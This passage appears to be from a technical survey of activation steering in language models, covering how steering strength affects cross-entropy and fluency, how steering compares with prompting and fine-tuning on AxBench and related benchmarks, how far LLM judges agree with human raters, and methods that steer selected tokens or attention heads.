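where $d$ is the number of entries, $g$ is a vector of learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

As $\alpha$ grows, the inputs to the later layers stay limited in size, and so do the updates those layers add to the residual stream. The residual stream carries the steering term $\alpha v$ to the end, where it outweighs everything else. The final normalisation removes the length of the final state, so the scores approach $W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

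For example, adding $v=(3,0)$ at a strength of 100 moves the states (1,2) and (−5,10) to (301,2) and (295,10). Scaled to length 1, these are (1.00, 0.01) and (1.00, 0.03). The two states pointed in quite different directions before the shift, but now they point in almost the same direction.

A model steered this strongly predicts the same next-token distribution after every prompt, and its cross-entropy levels off at that distribution's cross-entropy. The proof requires adding the vector at every token position, so it doesn't cover methods such as Activation Addition, which changes only the first few positions.

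### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward 12 attributes, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. In the main experiments, the target set was 500 texts that Gemma 3 12B wrote to express the attribute, and the source set was 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each text and added the resulting vector at every position of the prompt, usually in a middle layer.

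The researchers also plotted the eight single tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The tokens usually suited the attribute, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The list for lying was more mixed, with both "thieves" and "truth". Since the researchers chose tokens that were probable at high strength, the plots show little about the rest of the vocabulary.

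At the last layer, the dominant tokens were generally those with extreme values of $M$, as the theory predicts, but at intermediate layers they generally were not. This is plausible because the simplified model has no layers between the steered vector and the final scores, whereas a vector steered in the middle of a network passes through many more layers.

The sigmoid was the least reliable prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it partially verified and "more often true than false". To test it, they had the models write 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at each strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the attribute was present. The curves were less regular for lying than for joy, and less regular for Llama 2 than for the other models. Steering early layers gave erratic results.

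Some failures came from the models. At certain strengths the most probable token was a dash or a full stop, so the output degenerated before the attribute's words could become the most probable. Others came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a more precise instruction to the judge removed most of it.

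The judge was also usually instructed to accept a text if it contained one word related to the attribute, even if the sentence made no sense. A text consisting only of "happiness" would count as joyful. The upper end of the sigmoid therefore shows that the attribute's words are present, but not that the text is readable.

The results for cross-entropy were cleaner. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, and it levelled off at large strengths in all models. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) had reported a quadratic trend in experiments, but in theory that trend should hold only near zero. The MMLU score also fell as steering toward evil got stronger. The patterns for tokens and attributes persisted with only ten texts in each set.

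### Does steering always make a model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the quadratic law that steering necessarily degrades global performance. In their setting, the same is true of any change to the output probabilities, because the model is perfectly trained and any other distribution would predict the training text less well.

Real models are not perfectly trained, so the rise in cross-entropy also has a linear term. Its coefficient is the average of $M$ under the model's probabilities minus the average under the true ones. Suppose the true probabilities in the example were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, while the model's were still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The model would then underestimate the attribute, and steering at a strength of 0.25 would lower cross-entropy by 0.03 nats.

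Small improvements of this kind do occur, for example, with the wedding vector on unrelated sentences and with Inference-Time Intervention on Wikipedia text in the LinEAS experiments.

Predicting the training text is often not the goal. A model that matched web text perfectly would write insults as often as people on the web do. Any method that made it politer would raise its cross-entropy on that text, and this part of the increase is the intended effect. People or other models also have to judge the quality of what the steered model writes, because cross-entropy on existing text doesn't measure it.

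The effect of steering on other tasks depends on the vector and the task. Li and colleagues' truthfulness vectors also raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a method that improved a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on common-sense questions and school mathematics over a broad range of strengths. Accuracy began to decline only at 0.5, the highest strength tested. In contrast, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that adding fixed vectors to the attention queries of Llama 3.1 8B quickly worsened its performance on other tasks, and that every increase in strength made it worse. An assumption in Wolf and colleagues' bound may explain part of this difference. The bound covers only questions unrelated to the vector, and a truthfulness vector is related to a test of factual knowledge.

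### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the highest strength at which the output hasn't clearly degenerated, for example by concentrating on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. The second is to find a strength below that one that produces most of the attribute while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

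In the three-token example, a budget of 0.2 nats allows perplexity to rise by 22 percent. The quadratic estimate then gives a maximum strength of 0.57, and the exact formula gives 0.53, which raises the attribute's probability from 30 to 60 percent. In a real model, a developer has to measure both curves. The procedure narrows the range of strengths to search, but the developer still has to search within it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not compare the procedure with other ways of choosing the strength.

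Others already use similar budgets. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers models to correct answers when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. The number of corrected answers peaked at a middle strength, but some of the best strengths failed checks for side effects, so the experiments used other strengths. The choice of quality measure also matters. When Dalili and colleagues tuned the baselines for COBRAS, some higher strengths improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA but lowered the quality of answers to general requests. This was clearest with ODESteer, one of the baselines, on Mistral and Llama.

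A strength that works for one model may be useless for another. The recommended ranges for ODESteer were 3 to 4 on Mistral 7B and 20 to 23 on Falcon 7B. One reason is that hidden states vary in length between models and layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical length in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. With that paper's scaling, the same coefficient produced a shift 2.5 times as large at the later layer, and the text became incoherent.

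It helps to express steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the length of the hidden state. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) uses ratios from 0.05 to 0.5 to steer stories between calm and stormy weather. It tests eight ratios at each of 28 layers and scores both control and coherence. Steering from calm to storm was easier than the reverse, so the ratio may need to differ by direction.

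The strength can also vary from token to token, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) lists several rules for setting it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) bases the strength on the hidden states, which appear to fall into separate regions for English and Chinese text. To steer from one language to the other, the proposed rule moves each state to the most stable point of the neighbouring region. As an upper bound for such rules, the experiments included an ideal method that uses the best strength for every example. Even this method failed on some hidden states, mainly those in the middle of an English word, because no strength produced Chinese there.

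## What steering costs in fluency, measured against prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to grade the quality of what steered models write. It also graded prompting and fine-tuning, the usual alternatives to steering, and both scored much higher than steering with a difference of means. Studies from 2026 tested how far this result depends on the model, the task and the way of measuring fluency.

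### Three scores and a harmonic mean

The 500 concepts in AxBench come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Another model describes what each direction seems to stand for, such as islands or dog training. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. AxBench tested steering at two layers in each of two models, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

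In the test, the model answers ten general instructions per concept while being steered. The judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An ordinary average would reward a model for ignoring the steering, because a fluent, relevant answer without the concept scores 0, 2 and 2, which averages 1.33. A text that only repeats the word "island" might score 2, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.67. The harmonic mean is zero for both. An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points gets 1.5.

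Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They chose the one with the best overall score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. This keeps the answers used to choose a strength out of its reported score, but choosing among 14 strengths from five answers is noisy. Some concepts probably ended up with a poor strength, which lowers only the steering methods' scores, since prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose.

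| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
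| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(For prompting, a language model writes a suitable prompt for each concept. LoRA trains small matrices that add to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the hidden states. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues propose, trains a single steering vector by gradient descent.)

The difference of means scores higher than the sparse autoencoder, which takes far more computation to train, but only about a quarter as high as prompting. It scores roughly twice as high at the earlier layer of each model as at the later one. As in the experiments with Inference-Time Intervention, detecting a concept well doesn't guarantee producing it well. Probe weights and the difference of means recognise texts that contain a concept equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half that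 of the difference of means.

AxBench's data collection may put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target texts and Gemma the source texts, so the vector also contains differences between the two models' styles. The source texts also mix prose, code and mathematics, while the target texts for a concept come from one of these genres.

### Adding carrots and removing insults

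A single overall score doesn't show which of the three qualities a method makes worse. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) reports the three separately. It tests Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in base and instruction-tuned versions.

Their 60 concepts are ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each. An instruction-tuned Mistral 7B wrote 400 sentences about every concept. These sentences form the target set, and sentences about the other concepts form the source set. For each combination of concept, model and method, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from prompts such as "Describe a place". They compared five methods:

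- Inference-Time Intervention with the probe direction
- Contrastive Activation Addition
- Linear-AcT
- a prompt that declares the model an expert on the concept
- LoRA fine-tuning on the 400 sentences, for 30 training steps

In the base models, steering methods that succeeded in adding the concept also made the text much less fluent and relevant to the prompt. Much of the loss came from repetition. For example, when steered toward carrots with Linear-AcT, SmolLM3 repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, Contrastive Activation Addition best balanced concept and fluency. This result is credible because four of the six researchers had helped develop Linear-AcT, a competing method. Prompting and fine-tuning added the concept more reliably than steering and produced more fluent text.

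The sampling settings may have made the loops worse. The models sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together made up 60 percent of the probability, with no penalty for repeated words. Sampling from the full distribution would give them more chances to leave a loop.

For toxicity, the order reversed. On TET, the harder set of prompts from the LinEAS experiments, all three steering methods removed more toxicity than fine-tuning or prompting did. Macocco and colleagues fitted the steering methods on 356 very toxic and 379 harmless texts from RealToxicityPrompts. They fine-tuned on 455 toxic openings with harmless continuations, and they prompted with requests for kind or harmless text.

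The sigmoid from the simplified model may explain why the tasks differ. A carrot is very unlikely in the description of a place, so its probability starts on the flat part of the curve, and raising it takes strong steering, which also damages the text. Toxic continuations of TET prompts are already much more common before steering, so moderate steering changes their probability noticeably.

The result covers only simple prompts and light fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning outperformed LinEAS on TET. Macocco and colleagues note that automatically optimised prompts might do better than theirs, and that toxicity was the only attribute they tried to remove.

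### Why perplexity misses the damage

Macocco and colleagues also checked which low-compute measures agree with the judge's fluency scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They compared 48 averages, one for each of the eight models with each of the five methods and with no method. The correlation with fluency was 0 for perplexity, computed with a separate 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.81 for the type-token ratio (the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words).

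Four example texts from the paper's appendix show how this can happen. The type-token ratios below come from counting the words in each text, ignoring capitalization. The last column gives each text's similarity to the word "carrot", measured with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with related meanings lie close together.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Similarity to "carrot" |
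|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.3 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| A sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.5 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The question about the carrot has the highest, although it is grammatical. It is short, so the scoring model has little context, and "carrot" is a surprising word there. Fine-tuned models often wrote fluent but unusual text, such as a comparison of rustling fabric to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which also raised perplexity. Perplexity therefore doesn't reliably distinguish simple prose from a loop, or original text from broken text. Over all 48 combinations, these cases cancelled out.

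This weakens the first evidence that Linear-AcT adds concepts well, because perplexity was the only measure of output quality and would not have revealed loops like these. Perplexity also did not reveal the repetition caused by Makarov's blurred transport plan.

The type-token ratio is also an imperfect measure of fluency. A list of random words can score the maximum of 1, and short texts score higher than long ones because common words recur less often in them. In this study, the fine-tuned, instruction-tuned models wrote shorter texts with a more varied vocabulary, and instruction-tuned models were also more fluent. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore reflect differences between instruction-tuned and other models rather than damage done by steering. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for future methods that affect fluency in subtler ways than repetition.

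Simple measures of success worked better. Similarity to the concept's name correlated at 0.97 with the judge's concept score, and a toxicity classifier correlated at 0.96 with the judge's toxicity score. But in the table, repeating "carrot" gives a higher similarity than two sensible sentences about carrots, so the similarity measure needs a separate check for repetition.

### How well the judges agree with people

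These correlations are only as reliable as the judge, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters. To test it, Macocco and colleagues themselves scored 1,200 continuations without knowing which method had produced them. They used a weighted kappa to measure agreement, counting a two-point difference twice as heavily as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance to the prompt. It was 0.86 for toxicity, on a separate set of 200 texts.

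The judge and the human raters gave the same fluency score to about 85 percent of the texts. They agreed less often on relevance because a model asked to explain a belief would often define the word "belief" instead. The judge tended to give these answers full marks, while the human raters gave them one point.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement on fluency between human raters and its judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The paper proposes Contrastive Covariance Steering, which removes from a difference of means the variation that other concepts share. 23 people rated 296 answers from AxBench, produced by five methods, including no steering. The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.55 for both concept and relevance, but only 0.19 for fluency.

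The raters gave full marks for fluency to 77 percent of the answers. The judge gave 175 of the 296 only one point, and its scores were 0.33 points lower on average. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the human scores being so close to the maximum. That must be part of the reason, because scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The raters agreed well enough on fluency, giving identical scores in 71 percent of comparisons, but most answers had only one rater, so the human scores are noisy too.

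The two studies are consistent if the judges are good at detecting collapse but poor at finer distinctions. Macocco and colleagues drew their sample from every combination of model and method, including many that produced easily recognised loops. Xenos and colleagues used the best settings they had found for each method, so most of the texts were readable and the remaining differences were small.

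They also report that humans and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. But that ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, and the methods differ most in how often the concept appears. So the agreement supports the judge's overall ranking, but not a claim that one readable method is slightly more fluent than another.

### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

Macocco and colleagues found that in instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the concept appeared in barely more texts with the steering methods than without them. Most continuations were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Fluency stayed close to the maximum, as one would expect if the steering did almost nothing. Toxicity fell at least mildly in most cases.

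Other experiments contradict the idea that models generally resist steering. Panickssery and colleagues had already steered the chat versions of Llama 2. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, the same model Macocco and colleagues used, also with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Xenos and colleagues asked for short texts about everyday activities and steered toward seven emotions. A judge rated the strength of the emotion from 0 to 100, and only settings that scored above 85 for both fluency and relevance counted. On Qwen3-8B, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the emotion score from 19.7 to 61.9, close to the 66.3 from prompting. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, it reached 78.9, slightly more than prompting.

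The two studies applied the vector differently. Xenos and colleagues added it to the residual stream at one layer and tried strengths up to the full length of the hidden state. Macocco and colleagues added it to the attention outputs of all layers and reported one result for each method and model. A setting that suits a base model may be too weak for its instruction-tuned version, and Macocco and colleagues recommend trying a range of settings where a method allows it.

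The task matters as well. On AxBench's concepts, the same method raised Qwen3-8B's overall score only from 0.15 to 0.41, compared with 1.05 for prompting. A story about grocery shopping can be sad without changing its subject, but making it about carrots or pharmaceutical regulation conflicts with the instruction. Instruction-tuned models are trained to stay on task, and Macocco and colleagues observed that theirs followed the prompt and expressed the concept less. Resistance to steering is therefore probably stronger for unrelated topics than for tone.

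Steering has another drawback in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B on five AxBench concepts through 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The next table gives the share of replies that scored at least one point, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | Concept present, start | Concept present, end | Fluent, start | Fluent, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
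| Prompting | 91% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 51% | 50% | 65% | 13% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% | 59% | 83% | 76% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95% | 98% | 98% | 83% |

Prompted replies stay fluent as the conversation goes on, though the concept fades, whereas steering with a plain fixed vector preserves the concept but makes the model start repeating itself. Each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next, so early repetition makes later repetition more likely, while the vector keeps pushing in the same direction. A test of single replies would miss most of this decline.

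### Twenty-three methods and five languages

Steering can damage more than fluency and relevance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models from AxBench. Besides the presence of the concept, they measured fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and refusals of harmful requests. They divided the decline on each of eleven side-effect measures by that measure's range and averaged the results with equal weight. They then plotted this average against the concept score over a range of strengths, rather than comparing methods at a single strength.

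No steering method achieved a higher concept score than prompting without larger side effects, on either model. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, a trained method that acts on all layers and adapts its strength to each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 of the range. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, but not when the wider set of side effects is counted. This result also depends on weighting all eleven measures equally, which not every developer would do. Methods that need no training, including the difference of means, generally had the worst balance between concept score and side effects.

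These experiments avoid the mismatch in style between AxBench's paired examples, because a single model wrote both texts of each pair in answer to the same instruction. The difference of means still did badly, so that mismatch can't be the main reason for its low score on AxBench.

Yang and colleagues fitted every method on English texts and also tested it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each cell in the table gives the change from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model on the judge's scale from 0 to 2, first for English and then averaged over the other four languages.

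| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Steering with the difference of means loses 0.83 points of fluency for every point of concept gained in English, and about 1.9 points in the other languages. Prompting loses less than 0.02 in both cases. A-PSR changes the hidden states without ruining fluency, but it makes the answers considerably less relevant.

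The vector adds the concept just as well in other languages as in English, so it must encode more than English words, but its side effects more than double. Some of this increase may come from the steering strength, which Yang and colleagues chose for the best overall score on the English instructions and kept for the other languages. A lower strength might have worked better there.

In these experiments, the difference of means has the practical advantage of needing less data than A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1. With only a few examples, it achieves much of the effect it has with all 144.

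### Are larger models easier or harder to steer?

Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective at adding concepts as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6B to 8B to 14B parameters, while prompting became more effective. They suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies that are harder to change. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) concludes instead that larger and newer models are more steerable.

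The *Science* paper computes its vectors with Recursive Feature Machines. As *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains, such a machine fits a predictor $f$ that estimates from a hidden state $h$ whether the text contains the concept. It then averages, over the $n$ examples, the products of the predictor's gradient with itself:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top.$$

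The machine uses this matrix to refit the predictor and repeats the two steps several times. The steering vector is the matrix's main eigenvector, the direction along which the prediction changes most. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the method chooses the one that points toward the examples containing the concept. The method only uses gradients of the small predictor, so steering still needs no backward pass through the language model.

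The two studies differ in several ways that could produce opposite trends:

- **Models.** Macocco and colleagues compared sizes within one family, Qwen3. The *Science* paper's conclusion combines size with age, so better training of newer models may explain part of it.
- **Layers.** The *Science* paper steers every block of the network with its own vector. Macocco and colleagues changed the attention outputs or the normalisation layers.
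- **Strengths.** The *Science* paper's algorithm multiplies the vectors by an adjustable coefficient, which a researcher can tune to each model. Macocco and colleagues reported a single result for each method and model, so a larger model may just have needed a stronger push.
- **Tasks.** A decline in adding carrots to unrelated prompts need not apply to moods or ways of speaking, which compete less with the prompt.

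AxBench is a useful check on whether larger models are harder to steer, because it compares two sizes of the same family and selects a steering strength for each concept. From 2 to 9 billion parameters, the difference-of-means score rises slightly at the earlier layer and falls slightly at the later one. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, A-PSR's gain in concept grew slightly with size. Neither result shows a large improvement with size or supports a general loss of steerability, at least up to 9 billion parameters.

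The evidence is more consistent on how steering compares with prompting. In AxBench, prompting's score rose by about half from the smaller to the larger model, and Macocco and colleagues saw the same trend in Qwen3. So a fixed vector falls further behind a well-written prompt in larger models, even if they are as steerable as small ones.

### A model pretrained to be steered

All of these methods change a model after pretraining, which didn't prepare it for such changes. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model called Mancelle with a separate input for steering. They divided the training documents into segments, used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features in each segment, and grouped these features into 844 units, such as related topics. During pretraining, an encoder received some units present in the next segment and some absent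 from it. The part of the model that generates text can read from this encoder but can't alter it.

A model could learn to ignore the features if the preceding text already made the next segment predictable. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents at 15 percent of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to other documents, so that only the features indicate what comes next at these points. The model also learns to predict the features of its next segment, which lets it write without outside instructions. To steer it, a developer mixes these predictions with the difference between the mean features of texts with the concept and texts without it.

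On 100 AxBench concepts, Mancelle expressed the concept more strongly than Pythia 2.8B did with a difference of means, a probe, LoRA or prompting. Pythia is an older model of similar size, which Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same conversations as Mancelle, except those written to express random concepts. The difference of means came close only at steering strengths where fluency and relevance had collapsed. A 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle also did better than a conventional model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, so the advantage doesn't depend on the choice of Pythia.

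But one further baseline, a prompted Pythia, steered more strongly than Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on the conversations they had left out before, with each concept named in the prompt. They think this comparison favours Pythia, but it still suggests that, for ordinary use, training on steered conversations can achieve as much as a special input. Mancelle steered about as strongly as prompted versions of Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3, which were trained on over 20 times as much text, but its answers were of lower quality.

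It also does slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on tests of general ability, scoring 35.0 percent against 38.6 on MMLU and 14.0 against 15.2 on a programming test. Castillo and colleagues blame the small dataset, which the model went through almost ten times. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

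## Changing where and how strongly the vector is applied

Several methods from 2026 keep a single steering direction but vary which tokens, attention heads or hidden states it acts on, or how far it moves them. The papers all report better text, but weaker steering also improves text, because it reduces the damage along with the attribute. Distinguishing a better trade-off between attribute and text quality from weaker steering requires a comparison at equal attribute strength, such as Makarov's at matched toxicity.

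### Steering randomly chosen tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, let chance decide which tokens to steer:

$$h_t'=h_t+m_t\,\alpha v,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, drawn separately for each token. With $p=1$ this is ordinary steering. A second rule draws one number per text. With probability $p$ it steers the first 32 or 64 token positions and nothing after them, and otherwise it leaves the whole text alone.

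The vector comes from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers pick the ten features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the attribute, add up their directions and scale the sum to length 1.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the models continued highly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. In the other, they continued neutral comments, and steering was supposed to make the continuations fearful or sad. Classifiers scored the results. The researchers set the strength once, with every token steered, just below the point where perplexity and repetition rise sharply, and kept it fixed for all values of $p$.

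On Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95 percent of the full reduction in toxicity. For the two emotions, getting over 75 percent of the full effect required steering 70 percent of the tokens, which is hardly better than proportional. The next table gives figures for Gemma.

| Rule | $p$ | Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
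| Each token separately | 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Each token separately | 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Each token separately | 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 64 positions | 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 64 positions | 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| First 32 positions | 0.5 | 13% | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| First 32 positions | 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

The effect on toxicity rises sharply with the first few steered tokens and then levels off, while the effect on fear keeps growing with every additional one. For toxicity, the effect depends on the share of texts that get any steering and almost not at all on the length of the opening window, so steering the first 32 positions apparently produces most of it. For fear, the longer window roughly doubles the effect.

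Perplexity and repetition on Gemma rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens does help preserve text quality. Lowering the strength would also help, and the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that this is the better way to steer less. In their three-token setting, a strength of 1 on half of the tokens gives an average attribute probability of 0.57 and raises cross-entropy by 0.37 nats. A strength of 0.5 on every token gives 0.59 and raises cross-entropy by 0.18 nats. The increase in cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength, so for the same average strength, it is smaller when every token is steered weakly than when some are steered strongly.

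Real text may behave differently, because a steered word stays in the context and influences everything after it. An experiment could settle this by comparing sparse steering with weaker steering of every token at the same toxicity or fear. Eshraghi and colleagues run a similar experiment, searching for the best strength at each $p$, subject to a limit on lost fluency. They find that the best strength rises as $p$ falls, but they do not report how much fear each combination produced.

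Steering each token separately also outperformed a prompt in five of the six combinations of model and task. The models appear to be base versions, which are not trained to follow requests, so this is a weak test of prompting.

### Restoring the length and clamping the projection

All of these runs included three safeguards. The first rescales the steered state to the length it had before:

$$h'\leftarrow h'\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h'\rVert}.$$

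Adding 5 to the first entry of (3,4) gives (8,4), and the length grows from 5 to 8.94. Rescaling (8,4) to the original length gives (4.47,2.24), which points in the same direction. Later layers normalise their inputs, so the next layer computes the same update with or without rescaling. That update is then added to the state, and it has a larger relative effect on a shorter state. Restoring the length therefore increases the influence of later layers relative to that of the vector.

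The second safeguard clamps the projection onto the vector. If $s=h'\cdot v$ lies outside a permitted range, here 0 to 40, the software moves the state along $v$ to the nearest limit:

$$h'\leftarrow h'+\big(\operatorname{clamp}(s,\gamma_{\min},\gamma_{\max})-s\big)\,v.$$

With an upper limit of 4, the state in the example would become (4,2.24). The upper limit stops steering from exaggerating the attribute. The lower limit matters when steering subtracts a vector, such as one pointing toward toxicity. It lets steering remove a state's component along the vector without making that component negative.

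The third safeguard doesn't touch the hidden states. It is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

On part of the toxicity task with Gemma, the safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to about 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. Eshraghi and colleagues switched all three on and off together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each. The penalty probably explains much of the fall in repetition. Repeated text is usually easy to predict, so the fall in perplexity more plausibly comes from rescaling and clamping.

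They argue that the safeguards don't weaken the steering, because the vector and its strength are the same in both conditions. But clamping limits how far a state can move, and rescaling reduces the vector's weight in later layers. Without toxicity scores for the two conditions, some of the improvement could come from weaker steering. COBRAS also restores the length of the hidden state, but as part of a different method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this step either.

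### Adding a trait breaks the text sooner than removing it

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for where in the network a trait arises. They studied six traits in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and being a "loser" (chronically helpless). They computed a persona vector for each trait, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each steered answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

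They first added and subtracted the vectors in the residual stream. Both reduced coherence, but it collapsed at smaller strengths and more steeply when steering amplified the trait. This held for all six traits in both models. MMLU scores barely changed, even when the text was incoherent, and scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only at larger strengths. Perplexity was also an unreliable warning, as it was in the experiments of Macocco and colleagues.

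Izawa and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how unusual the resulting text is. A model seldom writes malicious or helpless answers, so amplifying such a trait moves the output away from what the model normally produces, while suppressing the trait moves the output back. In the three-token example, a strength of 1 also raises cross-entropy more than a strength of −1 does. A strength that is safe for removing an attribute may therefore be too high for adding it.

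### Steering three attention heads

To find the source of a trait, the researchers computed a difference of means separately for the output of every attention and feed-forward step. In the residual stream, the persona vector changes direction abruptly after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and stays nearly constant from there on. Within that layer, they scored each head by its contribution:

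$$s_i=\Big\langle W_i v_i,\ \sum_j W_j v_j\Big\rangle.$$

Here $v_i$ is the difference of means of head $i$'s output, and $W_i$ maps that output into the residual stream. The heads' scores add up to the squared length of the layer's total difference, so each score is one head's share of it. A head that works against the trait has a negative score.

Three heads in each model scored high for every one of the six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. The steering rule changes only these three and leaves the rest of the network alone:

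$$o_i'=o_i+\alpha v_i.$$

Inference-Time Intervention also steers selected heads, but it ranks them by probe accuracy.

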